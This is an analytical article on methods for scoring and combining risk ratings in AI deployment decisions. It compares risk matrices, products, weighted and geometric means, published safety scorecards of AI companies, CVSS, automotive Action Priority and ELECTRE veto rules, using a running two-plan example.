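Numbering the levels in the running example from 0 instead of 1 cuts Plan A's product from 64 to 0 and leaves Plan B ahead with 8. The judgments about both plans are the same, but the product now acts as a veto rule, because any plan with the bottom rating on even one factor gets the lowest possible score, however good its other ratings are.

Of the 256 possible combinations of four ratings, 175 include at least one bottom rating and therefore score 0. Plan A ties with a plan that has the bottom rating on everything. A developer may well want a veto on poor governance, but it should choose one deliberately and give its reasons. Here the veto would result from how someone numbered the form, possibly without anyone noticing.

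When ratings are multiplied on a scale where higher numbers mean more danger, a zero can hide a serious risk. If likelihood runs from 0 to 4 and 0 means "very unlikely", a very unlikely catastrophe scores 0, the same as a very unlikely nuisance. Krisper points out that this violates two basic requirements for a measure of risk. A real risk should get a positive score, and a larger risk should not get a lower score than a smaller one. Multiplying by zero would be correct if the rating were a true probability, because an impossible event has no expected harm, but a "very unlikely" event can still happen. Assessors would give the lowest likelihood rating to the sort of catastrophes that AI frameworks cover.

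### Cox's results on risk matrices

An organisation could avoid all of these problems by filling in its matrix by hand, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that the matrix would still have serious limits. The results apply however the organisation chooses the cells' colours, provided the colours are meant to reflect probability times severity.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that works through the proof, explains the three conditions that Cox sets for a sensible matrix:

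- **Weak consistency:** every risk in the top category has a higher expected harm than every risk in the bottom category.
- **Betweenness:** a small increase in likelihood and severity cannot take a risk straight from the bottom category to the top one.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks with equal expected harm get the same colour, as far as this is possible. Cox enforces this only for the top and bottom categories.

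A risk matrix cannot be fully consistent because the edges of its cells are horizontal and vertical. When severity is plotted against likelihood, all risks with the same expected harm lie on a curve that slopes down from left to right. The cell edges cannot follow this curve, so some cells contain risks from both sides of it.

With three colours, only one three-by-three matrix meets the three conditions. The left column and bottom row, where severity or likelihood is lowest, are green. The top right cell is red and the other three cells are yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has only one acceptable colouring, with four red cells in the top right corner.

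Even this matrix rates some risks wrongly. If likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and each has three equal bands, the colours cover the following ranges.

| Colour | Number of cells | Lowest expected harm | Highest expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Yellow | 3 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Red | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |

The ranges of expected harm overlap, so a green risk can be worse than a yellow one. A risk with likelihood 0.9 and severity 0.3 is green and has an expected harm of 0.27, while a risk with 0.4 on both scales is yellow and has an expected harm of 0.16. Cox points out this kind of reversal, and also that matrices can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. The expected harms of two yellow risks, for example, can differ by a factor of six.

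The colours guarantee that two risks are ranked correctly only when one is red and the other is green. If likelihoods and severities are independent and spread evenly over the grid, about 12% of random pairs meet this condition. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs (for example, less than 10%).

Matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Alongside the two risks above, a third with likelihood 0.3 and severity 0.9 would be rated green, with an expected harm of 0.27. A company that used the matrix to choose only one of the three to deal with would choose the yellow risk, which has the smallest expected harm. The matrix ranks the yellow risk above each green one and is wrong both times, whereas a coin toss would pick the bigger risk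 half the time. Cox calls matrices that do worse than chance in this way "worse than useless". AI misuse may well have this pattern, with petty fraud common and attacks that kill many people rare.

Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which the matrix in US military standard 882C ranks the smaller of two risks higher. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small spills count as negligible in severity, so the first leak gets a medium score and the second a high one. Over a week, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the second.

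Cox also doubts that assessors can place uncertain consequences in a severity category objectively. Suppose a cyberattack has a 90% chance of doing $1 million of damage and a 10% chance of doing $1 billion. An assessor would call it minor if they considered the typical outcome, but catastrophic if they considered the worst. The average damage, about $101 million, matches neither outcome. Talbot advises assessors to rate the worst credible outcome, which gives everyone the same instruction, but they can still disagree about what is credible.

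How much of this applies to AI depends on whether a developer wants to rank risks by expected harm. In the three-by-three matrix above, the lowest likelihood band runs up to one in three, so a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green. Few people would accept that for a catastrophe. A developer could use much narrower bands at the bottom of the scale, or could decide that a catastrophe should count for more than its expected harm. In the second case, some of Cox's reversals would no longer be errors, but the developer would have to explain what its colours represent. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements built into them.

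### Twenty-four problems, and a defence

Krisper goes further and argues for replacing risk matrices with probability distributions and real units. He lists 24 problems, arranged by the stages of an assessment: choosing the factors, rating them, combining the ratings, ranking the results and deciding what to do. Some, such as undefined arithmetic and arbitrary thresholds, come from using ordinal scales. Others come from raters, who avoid the ends of a scale and judge the same case differently on different days.

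His example of a reversed ranking compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-level scales, the car gets a 2 for impact and a 3 for frequency, for a score of 6. The plane gets a 4 and a 1, for a score of 4. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week makes only 26, so the reversal is even worse than he suggests.)

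Some of the 24 problems also affect quantitative methods. Krisper accepts that these methods can leave out an important factor too, and that with either approach years may pass before anyone learns whether an assessment was right. That delay matters a great deal for AI catastrophes, because a developer that replaced "unlikely" with "0.3%" could multiply the figure but might never find out whether it was accurate.

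Talbot defends matrices mainly as an aid to discussion, saying they keep a workshop on track, direct managers to the biggest risks and present a lot of information at a glance. Talbot agrees with Cox's limitations but replies that most of them cause trouble only when people use a matrix by itself. Talbot also argues that any risk among the ten worst needs attention, and that whether it comes third or fourth hardly matters. In Talbot's example, assessors first rate a minor injury from slipping on a wet kitchen floor as unlikely, then raise the rating after finding more than seven cases in ten years of incident records. The risk is still low, but fixing the pipe would cost very little, so a sensible manager would fix it anyway.

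This defence is convincing for a long list of risks that somebody will go on to think about, because looking up the records was useful whatever the final score. The defence gives much less support to a rule such as "deploy if no score exceeds 12", where the score alone determines the decision and a small error near the limit changes the outcome. Talbot describes matrices as tools for supporting decisions, not for making them.

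### Car makers replace a product with a table

In 2019 the car industry's main handbook on failure analysis replaced the risk priority number with a method called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). Two trade bodies, the American AIAG and the German VDA, wrote the new handbook together. They began working together because suppliers were confused by having to rate the same failures with different tables for European and North American customers, not because the number's arithmetic was flawed. According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), the attempt to align those tables grew into a full revision.

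Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they now look up the three ratings in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority. For a high priority, the team must act or document a justification for not acting. For a medium priority it should do one or the other, and for a low priority it doesn't have to do either. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

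Barsalou compares two failures that both have a risk priority number of 120. The first has severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2, meaning it threatens somebody's life but the checks are excellent. The second has severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10, meaning the customer would barely notice it but the checks are very poor or absent. Action Priority is high for the first and low for the second. The old method partly addressed such cases. It already required attention for any failure with severity 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number (Quality Digest, 2020).

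To see how much the change matters, Barsalou simulated 10,000 random combinations of ratings. Of these, 5,141 had a risk priority number of at least 100, a threshold for action that some experts have recommended, and 3,199 had a high Action Priority. Using that threshold would have missed 249 of the combinations with a high Action Priority and required action on 625 with a low one. The figures for a real factory would differ because its ratings would not be random.

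The table replaces arithmetic on ranks with its designers' judgments, such as that a threat to life deserves more attention than poor checks on a trivial defect. Some of these judgments are less cautious than the old product. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 1 and detection 10 could kill somebody, and checks would be unlikely to catch it. Its risk priority number is 100, which would have called for action under Barsalou's threshold. The table gives it a low priority, as it does every failure with occurrence 1. That is reasonable if engineers have good records showing that the cause almost never arises. An AI developer that copied the table would be relying just as heavily on a likelihood rating without such records to support it.

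Barsalou also stresses that Action Priority ranks actions and does not measure risk. Two failures rated high priority both need work, but the table does not show whether one is twice as dangerous as the other.

### A vulnerability score built from expert comparisons

Computer security went through a similar change. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a nonprofit that supports security incident response teams, gives software flaws a severity score from 0 to 10. Critics had questioned the equation used in version 3 because it had some features that were unintuitive and that the specification did not justify. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, therefore tested whether the equation captured the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS. NIST reasoned that if it did, the security community could use the equation without worrying about how it worked inside.

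Version 4 starts from expert opinion instead, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). The ratings that describe a flaw can combine in about 15 million ways, too many for anyone to rank, so FIRST's working group sorted the combinations into 270 sets of similar ones. Experts then compared the sets with each other and judged which was more severe. The group turned these judgements into a ranking using Elo ratings, the method that ranks chess players by who beats whom.

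Next, five of the group's more than 30 members marked on the ranking where each category ends and the next begins, such as "medium" and "high", and the group averaged their choices. It then fitted the sets within each category into that category's version 3 score range, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for "critical", and added small adjustments so that changing any single rating moves the score by at least 0.1.

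A gap in Elo points predicts how often an expert would call one set more severe than the other. It measures agreement among experts, not how much more damage one flaw would do, so a flaw that scores 9.0 is not three times as bad as one that scores 3.0. *CVSS v4*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, treats the scoring system as a set of decision tables that end in a word such as "high" instead of a numerical score.

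The new method replaces an unexplained formula with a ranking that people can trace back to actual comparisons. The group still had to choose which experts to ask, which combinations to treat as similar and whose boundaries to average. FIRST warns that the base score, which covers only a flaw's own characteristics, measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. To decide how urgently to fix a flaw, a company also has to consider whether attackers are exploiting it and how important the affected system is. The NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, publishes assessments of the base characteristics only, so companies have to add the rest themselves.

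An AI developer could try something similar with deployment plans. There are 256 possible combinations of ratings, slightly fewer than the 270 sets that FIRST's experts compared. Instead of multiplying the ratings, the developer would ask several people whether they would rather deploy a plan rated 4, 4, 4 and 1 or one rated 3, 3, 3 and 2, and would repeat the question for other pairs. The answers would at least be judgements about plans, but they would probably be less reliable than judgements about software flaws. Security experts had nearly 200,000 catalogued vulnerabilities to learn from by April 2023, while nobody has seen more than a few deployments of highly dangerous AI models.

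### What the EU Code accepts

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice lets developers use nearly any of these methods. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and in any adequate format, such as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution. The Code requires risk estimation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", but its examples include a qualitative matrix entry that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact.

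The Code joins that pair with a multiplication sign but does not define a product. It leaves each developer to describe and justify, under a separate measure, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers lack specific guidance on presenting their estimates without hiding uncertainty or the different ways harm could occur. They also point out that risk management standards do not require a single value for each risk, and that numerical scores can create false precision, especially when different kinds of risk are compared.

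The Code also accepts ranges of percentages and euros, which a developer can multiply. A 1–2% chance of €10–50 million in damage gives an expected harm between €100,000 and €1 million, and the width of that range shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the developer instead assigns numbers to verbal ratings and multiplies those, it loses information, because an "unlikely" risk with a "high" impact (2 × 4) and a "likely" risk with a "low" impact (4 × 2) both score 8.

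## Averages and weighted scores

The formula for expected harm combines likelihood and severity, but no formula connects a developer's safeguards with its governance. People usually combine factors as different as these by averaging them. The best-known public scorecards of AI companies' safety practices are averages. The sums in the running example are in effect averages too, since dividing each sum by four would not change the ranking.

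### What a weight does

Averages come in two main forms. The weighted arithmetic mean multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. The weighted geometric mean raises each rating to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In both, the weights add up to 1.

arithmetic mean = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

geometric mean = *x*₁^*w*₁ · … · *x*ₙ^*w*ₙ

In a weighted arithmetic mean, the weights determine how many points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another, although people who set them tend to think of them as shares of importance. If safeguards have a weight of 0.4 and governance 0.2, one point gained on safeguards makes up for two points lost on governance. This trade-off is the same for a developer with excellent governance as for one with almost none.

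With a geometric mean, ratings offset each other by percentage instead of by points. With the same two weights, a 1% rise in the safeguards rating makes up for a fall of about 2% in the governance rating. One point is a larger percentage of a low rating than of a high one, so a one-point change in a factor affects the result more when that factor's rating is low. A single zero rating makes the result zero, as with a plain product.

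Suppose governance in the running example has weight *w* and the other three factors share the rest equally. Plan A's arithmetic mean is then 4 − 3*w* and Plan B's is 3 − *w*, so Plan A leads until governance has half the weight. With geometric means, Plan A leads only until governance has about 29%. At equal weights of 25%, Plan A leads on both means, which matches its earlier wins by sum and by product. A supporter of Plan B could therefore ask for a heavier weight on governance or for a different mean. Either way, they would be making much the same claim about how bad a 1 is.

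Weights also depend on how the scale is numbered. Renumbering the four governance levels 1, 3, 5 and 7 without changing the weights makes each step in governance count twice as much in the arithmetic mean. So asking experts how important governance is won't settle its weight. It is more useful to ask them the most weakening of the safeguards they would accept in exchange for a safety committee.

### SaferAI's percentages

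SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published the most detailed weighted score of developers' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. SaferAI's researchers weighted each criterion by how much they thought it mattered for managing risk. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. For some criteria, a company can take the better of two scores, so thorough evaluation by outsiders can stand in for thorough evaluation by its own staff.

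SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers wanted more precision there, for example to distinguish a bare mention from no mention. But an average depends on how much each step is worth, which is a separate question from how precisely a scorer can tell two levels apart. For example, a framework that partially addresses two criteria (25% each) and one that moderately addresses the first but ignores the second (50% and 0%) both average 25%. If SaferAI had numbered its seven levels from 0 to 6, the first framework would have averaged 2 and the second 1.5.

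Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers also combined the highest score any company got on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 54%, three times the median.

The table gives the dimension scores of the top five companies. The last two columns recombine those rounded scores as a geometric mean and as an average that excludes governance.

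| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | SaferAI's total | Geometric mean | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 32.4 | 29.3 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 33.0 | 32.7 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 23.0 | 19.7 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 | 20.8 | 23.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 | 19.7 | 23.3 |

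Anthropic's first place depends on how the scores are combined. OpenAI would lead if governance had less than about 19% of the weight, and it leads on the geometric mean because its scores are more even. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, drops from third place to fifth if governance is left out. Anthropic would stay ahead of Cohere under any set of positive weights, because Cohere scored lower in all four dimensions.

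The total shows only that one company's document covers more of SaferAI's weighted checklist than another's. It does not mean that Anthropic controls 34% of its risks, or that its framework is four times as good as Cohere's. The criteria test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score well with capability thresholds set too high to catch anything. The scores also do not show whether companies keep their promises. The researchers note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

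The 54% needs similar care. For every criterion, at least one company has already committed to the level it assumes. This is decent evidence that the individual commitments are possible, but it doesn't show that one company could carry them all out together. The paper claims a safety benefit only if better frameworks actually reduce risk.

### Letter grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies on more than their published frameworks. For the July edition, the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies. It used 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from models' results on safety tests to protections for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers as American universities do,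 from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Averaging the domains lets a company offset a low grade in one with a high grade in another, even when the two cover very different matters. Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and a B+ for sharing information, and the two grades count equally. The Chinese company Z.ai failed three of the six domains and still passed overall with a D−. One of the indicators for sharing information is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Rewarding this is reasonable, but answering a questionnaire is much easier than working out how to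 control a very capable AI system, and companies that want a better average will tend to start with the easier tasks.

The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights. Each expert decides which ones matter most, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this discretion makes the grades less consistent. The advantage is that an expert who finds one indicator alarming can fail a company on the whole domain. But the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how each expert weighed the indicators. SaferAI's dimension scores are public, so anyone who disagrees with its weights can recalculate the overall score with different ones.

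The two scorecards rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead, mainly because its framework contained firmer commitments, while the institute used broader evidence and put Google DeepMind well ahead (2.01 to 1.32). Both could be right, since a company can have a better written framework than its rival but do less for safety in practice.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, had earlier advised against giving frameworks an overall grade. Only four companies had published a framework at the time. Their rubric has seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment of staff, transparency and external scrutiny. Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F, and multiple graders can report their average for each one.

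They stopped there because they thought the criteria were unlikely to be equally important. They imagine a framework that gets an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. They say it would not deserve praise, because it would be unlikely to keep risks acceptable even if the company followed it perfectly. If an A counts as 5 and an F as 0, this framework's average is about 3.6, between a B and a C.

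They also expected readers to average the grades in their heads anyway, with equal weights, and so suggested in a footnote that a formula might be needed after all. It multiplies the scores for three groups of criteria, each with its own weight:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplying the group scores penalises a low score in any group, as intended. The weights, however, don't affect the ranking, because doubling the first weight, for example, doubles every framework's total. To make effectiveness count for more in a product, the formula would have to raise the effectiveness score to a higher power, as the weighted geometric mean does.

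### When simple sums work

Crude weights have worked surprisingly well in some fields. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared experts' predictions with weighted sums of the same information. He called a model "proper" if it used the weights that best fit past outcomes, and "improper" if somebody chose the weights by intuition, set them equal or drew them at random.

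In one comparison, judges predicted the grades of psychology graduate students from ten facts about each student. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Weights fitted to past data reached 0.57 on new cases, and equal weights reached 0.60. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in their sample, a problem equal weights avoid because they aren't fitted to data. When the facts tend to rise and fall together, as test scores and earlier grades do, most sets of positive weights also rank people in nearly the same order.

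Dawes could check the predictions against the students' real grades. Severe AI harms are too rare for that, so nobody can show that equal weights predict safety as well as they predicted grades.

Dawes did think simple sums could help without such a record, and gave an example from the Denver police. Officials and the public were arguing over which bullets officers should use. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate the bullets for stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three ratings equally. They found a bullet that had more stopping power than the one in use but posed less risk of injury and less danger to bystanders.

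This is a strong argument for rating factors separately and writing the ratings down, but a weaker one for equal weights, because a bullet that is better on all three factors scores higher than the old one under any positive weights. Neither Plan A nor Plan B is better on every factor, so their ranking depends on the weights.

Summed scores are also less suitable when the concern is a rare disaster. A university that admits hundreds of students can accept a formula that is wrong about some of them, because it cares about the average result. A developer making a single release of a dangerous model cares a great deal about whether the formula is wrong about that release. A sum is most likely to mislead when a plan has an unusual profile, such as three 4s and a 1.

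Still, a committee of experts that weighs the same evidence without a formula has no record of predicting AI catastrophes either, and it may decide differently on a different day. A fixed formula at least gives the same total for the same ratings, and its assumptions are open to criticism. It is therefore useful as a check, because a committee that prefers the plan with the lower total should be able to explain what the total leaves out.

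### A dashboard with adjustable weights

Some designers let readers choose the weights. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, present a public website that scores AI models on the four main systemic risks in the EU Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

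Models may have seen public test questions in training, so the team did not count answers to the original wording. It rephrased each item in several ways and placed it in a realistic work setting with documents, a conversation history and some pressure to comply. Readers can choose an average view, which uses the scores from all these versions, or a worst-case view, which keeps only the model's lowest score on each item. Even the worst-case view averages those lowest scores across items, so a model that fails completely on one item and does well on the rest still gets a good mark.

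Worst-case scores were between 14 and 37 points lower than the averages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and Google's Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72, but Llama's worst-case score was 36 and Gemma's was 50. Llama's refusals evidently depended more on the wording of the request, which matters because a person who wants help with a weapon can keep rephrasing.

A slider on the dashboard brings in capability, since an obliging model is more dangerous if it is also clever. The team combines a safety score *s* with a capability score *c* as follows:

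score = *s*^(1 − *w*) · (100 − *c*)^*w*

This is a weighted geometric mean of the model's safety and its lack of capability. For a model with *s* = 90 and *c* = 60, a *w* of 0.5 gives a score of 60, the square root of 90 × 40. The table compares this model with a less capable and less safe one at other values of *w*.

| Weight on capability (*w*) | Safe, capable model (*s* = 90, *c* = 60) | Less safe, weaker model (*s* = 50, *c* = 20) |
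|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 73.5 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 63.2 |
| 0.75 | 49.0 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 |

First place in the ranking changes when *w* is about 0.46. The test results don't show whether *w* should be 0.4 or 0.5, and the team does not claim that they do. The slider is meant to show readers that the ranking depends on this choice. A developer that used such a score to approve a release would have to choose a value for *w* and justify it.

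A more basic doubt about the capability score is that it comes from a general intelligence index, so a model loses points for getting better at ordinary, harmless work. Ziosi and colleagues caution that even tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do and cannot measure risk by themselves. The figure 100 − *c* also depends on the index's ceiling. If the index's makers added harder questions and a model's *c* fell from 60 to 50, the model's score at *w* = 0.5 would rise from 60 to 67 even though the model had not changed.

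Readers may not notice such limits. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard, and 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

Reporting how unevenly risk is spread can reveal high ratings that an average hides. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), a method for rating the actions of AI agents, reports this spread alongside a weighted sum of risks on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose an action has ten equally weighted risks, nine rated 0.1 and one rated 1, the maximum. The total is 19, and the paper's sample thresholds would automatically approve anything below 30. But the measure of spread is 54 out of 100, and the paper recommends reviewing the outliers when the total is low and the spread is high. The threshold and the recommendation conflict, and a company that automated only the threshold would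 approve an action with the worst possible rating on one risk.

### The Human Development Index changes its mean

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme changed its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by life expectancy, education and income, from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean. Under the old formula, higher income could offset poor health at a constant rate. The designers wanted a low score on any one component to reduce the overall score more.

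Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the change had sharply reduced the value the index placed on longer lives in poor countries, a side effect few readers would spot. Zimbabwe was the extreme case, with a life expectancy of 47 years and an income of $176 a head in the 2010 figures. The index counts life expectancy from a minimum of 20 years, so one more year would have raised that component by 1/27, or 3.7%. It counts the logarithm of income from a minimum of $163, so Zimbabwe's income component was close to zero, and an extra 50 cents a head would also have raised it by 3.7%.

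In the index, a year of life in Zimbabwe was worth about 50 cents of yearly income. With an arithmetic mean of the same components, it would have been worth about $19. In Norway, it is worth around $6,000 with either mean. A poor country with a collapsing health system could therefore climb in the ranking with very modest economic growth.

Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who worked on the 2010 report, replied that the index measures people's capabilities, not their welfare, so its trade-offs don't put a price on life. That answers the charge that the index undervalues the lives of the poor, but the trade-offs still determine which changes move a country up. Ravallion did not want to return to the old mean either. He favoured a different formula that also limits compensation but behaves less oddly near the minimum.

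People choose the geometric mean for safety scores to stop a developer from hiding a terrible factor behind good ones, and a terrible factor does hold the score down. But a small improvement in that factor can also offset a large drop in another. If governance and safeguards have equal weights and governance rises from 1% to 2%, safeguards can fall from 90% to 45% without changing the score. The company would still have almost no governance, and its safeguards would be half as good by its own measure. Anyone who adopts a geometric mean should work out these trade-offs for very low ratings before relying on it.

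### Trading one risk for another

The trade-offs so far have been between qualities of one company, model or country. A weighted sum of risks goes further by letting a developer accept more of one kind of harm in return for less of another. If biological risk has three times the weight of cyber risk, a one-level fall in biological risk offsets a rise of up to three levels in cyber risk.

Under the "globally at least equivalent" principle that Ziosi and colleagues describe, a new French rail system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in service. This works fairly well because engineers can measure different kinds of accident in deaths and injuries among much the same passengers, and can compare the new system with an older one whose accident rates are known.

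Frontier AI has neither advantage. A developer that opened its model to more outside researchers might catch misaligned behaviour earlier but also make theft of the weights more likely. To decide whether the benefit at least offset the harm, it would need estimates of both risks in one unit. Earlier models provide only a limited baseline. Most of them were too weak to cause the harms in question, so the absence of catastrophes is little evidence about how a stronger model would behave.

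Even with good estimates, someone has to decide how much weight to give harm to different people. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that weighting fundamental rights against each other is a normative decision, because it can amount to accepting that a system will discriminate against some percentage of the people it affects. Trading one AI risk against another may likewise harm some people and benefit others, and a company's risk team has no obvious authority to choose between them.

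The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS for assessing AI applications, permits trade-offs between dimensions under stricter conditions. Ideally, every significant risk is at an acceptable level, but an assessor may accept a gap in one dimension if it stays within reasonable limits and the developer can plausibly show that a trade-off makes it unavoidable. For example, more openness about how a system works can help attackers, so a developer might have a good reason to disclose less than transparency alone would require.

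Plan A would have trouble meeting that condition. Its 1 for governance does not result from its strong safeguards, since giving a committee the right to object to a release does not weaken a filter. The developer could combine Plan A's models and protections with Plan B's committee and get ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 2, which would score higher than both plans under every set of positive weights. If the developer says the committee would take too much time, then it is trading safety for speed, which is not one of the four factors.

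## Rules in which the worst rating decides

Any average lets good ratings make up for a bad one to some extent. A developer that thinks some ratings are too bad to make up for needs a rule that gives the lowest rating more power. Four rules do this:

- **Minimum rule:** the overall rating equals the worst single rating.
- **Cap:** one factor sets a ceiling on the overall rating, and the other factors determine where it falls below that ceiling.
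- **Veto rule:** a rating below a set level on one factor blocks deployment, whatever the other ratings are.
- **Mixed rule:** a plan must reach a floor on every factor, and the developer averages the ratings only of plans that do.

The table applies these rules to the two plans and to a third that combines Plan A's protections with Plan B's safety committee. Under the cap in this example, the result is the worst of the first three ratings, but at most one level above the governance rating. The veto line and the floor are both at 2.

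| Rule | Plan A (4, 4, 4, 1) | Plan B (3, 3, 3, 2) | Combined plan (4, 4, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cap | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Veto | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mixed | Blocked | 2.75 | 3.5 |

All four rules rank Plan B above Plan A. The combined plan matches Plan B on governance and beats it on everything else, but only the mixed rule ranks it above Plan B. However, the mixed rule has the same problems as averaging for every plan that clears the floor.

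The results also depend on where the developer sets the limits. A veto line at 3 would block all three plans. If a governance rating of 1 capped the overall rating at 3 and a rating of 2 imposed no cap, Plans A and B would receive the same overall rating.

### A veto against a majority

Decision theorists have used vetoes since the 1960s. In 1968 Bernard Roy published the first of the ELECTRE methods, which compare options on many criteria. Bouyssou reports in *Outranking Methods* that people have used such methods to choose a highway route in France and to manage nuclear waste in Belgium.

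The basic version compares two options at a time. Option *x* "outranks" option *y*, meaning that it is at least as good overall, if it passes two tests:

*c*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *s*

*g*ⱼ(*y*) − *g*ⱼ(*x*) ≤ *v*ⱼ for every criterion *j*

In the first test, *c*(*x*, *y*) is the share of the total weight that belongs to criteria on which *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *s* is the majority required. A criterion adds its full weight whether *x* is slightly or far better, so the weights do not set how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another, as they do in an average. In the second test, *g*ⱼ is an option's rating on criterion *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the veto threshold. If *x* is worse than *y* by more than *v*ⱼ on even one criterion, it cannot outrank *y*, however large its majority.

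Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, give an example with four equally weighted criteria, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Option 2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

Option 1 has the higher average because its three small advantages outweigh its one large disadvantage. With a veto threshold of 3, its disadvantage of 3.1 on the fourth criterion stops it from outranking Option 2. Small changes in the ratings would alter either result. Raising Option 2's third rating from 7.3 to 7.5 would give it the higher average, and raising Option 1's fourth rating from 5.4 to 5.5 would reduce the gap to exactly 3 and remove the veto.

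A later version, ELECTRE III, makes this cutoff gradual. Opposition from a criterion starts at a lower threshold and grows with the gap until it becomes a full veto. It counts against an option only once it exceeds the share of votes in the option's favour. Suppose opposition starts at a gap of 2 and Option 1 has 75% of the votes. The method's "credibility" score for the claim that Option 1 is at least as good stays at 0.75 for a gap of 2.7, then drops to 0.6 at 2.8, 0.3 at 2.9 and zero at 3.

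If the four factors have equal weight, Plan A has 75% of the votes against Plan B. With a required majority of 70%, Plan A outranks Plan B unless the developer considers the step from 2 to 1 in governance large enough for a veto. With a veto, Plan B still doesn't outrank Plan A, because it has only 25% of the votes, so ELECTRE treats the two plans as incomparable.

ELECTRE's basic veto depends on the gap between two options, so it would never apply between two plans with equally terrible governance. A developer deciding on deployment usually needs a safety veto that compares each plan with a fixed threshold. Some ELECTRE methods work in a similar way, sorting options into categories one by one. Figueira and colleagues give four example categories: options nobody should carry out, options that need significant changes, options that need slight changes, and options anyone can recommend without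 reservation. Such categories would suit deployment plans well because developers usually respond to a bad rating by fixing something and applying again.

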